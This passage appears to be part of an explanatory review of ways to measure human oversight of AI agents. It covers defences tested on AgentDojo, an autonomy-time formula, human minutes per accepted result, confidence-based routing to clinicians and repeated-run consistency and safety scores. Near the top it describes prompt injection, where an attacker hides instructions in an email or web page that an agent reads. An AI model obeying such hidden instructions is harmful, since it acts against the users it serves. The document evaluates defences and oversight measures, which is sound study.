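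Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to test defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Their Basic agent needs approval for every consequential action. FIDES, an existing system, tracks which data are untrusted and needs approval only when an action fails a security rule. Prudentia, the researchers' own agent, also has access to the rules and plans its work to avoid breaking them. The table gives average results from five runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks.

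| Model and agent | Load | No interventions | At most one | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Basic | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5, Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o, Basic | 59.4 | 28.0% | 63.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3% | 54.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o, Prudentia | 23.8 | 42.5% | 58.4% | 61.4% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia did best on every measure. With GPT-4o, FIDES had by far the lowest load but completed the fewest tasks. The load excludes interventions on failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing the tasks that need the most help. This is visible in the completion rates, where FIDES was the best of the three when no interventions were possible and the worst when each task could have one.

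Prudentia interrupts the user less often partly by asking broader questions. Suppose an email contains ten to-do items that would each need approval. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the whole email, which replaces ten interventions with one, but a careful user still has to read all ten items.

In these tests, the researchers counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would have approved them. The AgentDojo measurements used tasks without attacks and counted only security approvals, not corrections or answers to ordinary questions. Like mean time to intervention, both measures exclude how long each intervention takes. Outside a benchmark, someone has to decide whether each task is complete, and any failure they missed would count as a success.

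### Autonomy time

Mean time to intervention describes when people stepped in, while *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) estimates when they will need to. The paper defines "autonomy time" as the expected time until the quality of a system's work falls below a set minimum. In the simplest model, this is the gap between current quality and the minimum, divided by the rate of decline. If 90% of an agent's work is acceptable, the minimum is 80%, and quality falls by 2 percentage points a week, the autonomy time is five weeks.

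Azevedo's full formula also subtracts a loss for the complexity of the workflow:

autonomy time = (highest achievable quality − minimum quality − loss from complexity) / rate of decline

He applies it to a reconstructed software project in which agents write, review and test code. The highest achievable quality is 0.86, the minimum is 0.75, the loss from complexity is 0.046 and the rate of decline is 0.012 per unit of time. The autonomy time is therefore (0.86 − 0.75 − 0.046)/0.012, or about 5.3 units. Small changes to the inputs have a large effect. Raising the minimum to 0.80, for example, would reduce the autonomy time to about 1.2 units.

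The model assumes that quality falls at a constant average rate, with random variation around it. It treats each output as right or wrong, and assumes that errors at different stages are independent once their inputs are known. These assumptions might suit an agent that processes invoices while suppliers gradually change their formats, but not one that works well until a software update breaks it overnight. If the average rate of decline is zero, the formula divides by zero, even though random variation could still take quality below the minimum.

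The evidence for the formula comes from simulations that share its assumptions. Under the formula, autonomy time is inversely proportional to the rate of decline, and this held across a hundredfold range of rates. But the formula overestimated the times by about 20%, so a team that relied on it would tend to check too late. Azevedo has not tested it on a working deployment, and he acknowledges that his simulated agents don't adapt to the people or systems correcting them.

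Azevedo's recommendation to record quality both before and after correction is useful even without the formula. It requires saving the agent's output before anyone changes it. In the reconstructed project, the code-review stage was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% afterwards. A team that looked only at the 90% might remove the corrections that produced it.

### Human minutes per accepted result

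Someone who wants to know whether an agent saves work can divide all the human time the agent requires by the number of results people accept. The total should include time spent on instructions, approvals, answers, review, repairs and audits, even for results that people reject.

Suppose an agent drafts 50 reports, of which staff accept 40. The staff spend 100 minutes on instructions, 60 on interventions during the runs, 200 on review and 120 on repairs. The total is 480 minutes, or 12 minutes per accepted report. Interventions take only an eighth of this time. If the mean time to intervention doubled and the time spent on interventions halved, the staff would save 45 seconds per accepted report.

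*Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes dividing the human burden of using an agent by the burden of doing the task without one. If using the agent takes 12 minutes of a person's time and writing the report by hand takes 30, the ratio is 0.4. If writing it by hand takes only 10 minutes, the ratio is 1.2 and the agent is creating work. The proposed burden also includes how hard the decisions are and how much accountability they involve, which a count of minutes leaves out. Combining these with minutes requires weights, which firms could reasonably set differently.

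The measure depends on what people are willing to accept. If the staff accepted all 50 reports without reviewing or correcting them, the time would fall from 12 minutes per report to 3.2, and nobody would know how many were wrong. Anyone comparing agents should therefore first set one standard for acceptance.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a reliability target and finds the cheapest form of supervision that meets it. The researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agent also states its confidence, and a rule determines whether its answer is accepted or the case goes to a clinician. The researchers chose the rule using one set of cases and tested it on another.

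Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, the system using GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases for review, while the one using Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%, a difference that can't be seen in the accuracy scores. However, the share of cases reviewed doesn't measure how long each review takes, and a 76% target still allows almost a quarter of cases to fail.

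### Reliability over repeated runs

An agent that completes a task once may fail the next time. One way to test this is to repeat each task and measure the share of tasks the agent completes on every attempt. If it has an 80% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is about 33%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate consistency from success. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then:

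outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. Suppose one agent always completes eight of ten tasks and never completes the other two, while a second has an 80% chance of completing each task. Both have an average success rate of 80%, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.36. The first is much easier to supervise, because staff can learn which two tasks to do themselves.

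An agent that always fails also gets a consistency score of 1, so the success rate has to appear beside that score. The number of attempts has to appear too, because with only a few attempts an agent can look more consistent than it is. On a task where the true chance of success is 50%, two attempts will have the same outcome half the time by luck, giving an average score of 0.5 when the correct score is 0.

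Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They measured reliability by consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence. Chatrath and colleagues point out, about a related measure, that testing consistency across repeated attempts leaves out human oversight and its cost. An agent could succeed on every attempt because someone rescues it each time, so a test that allows interventions should report them too.

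Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare disaster. To get a separate safety score, they multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, and subtract the result from 1. This score can still fail to distinguish frequent minor violations from rare grave ones. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a grave violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks.
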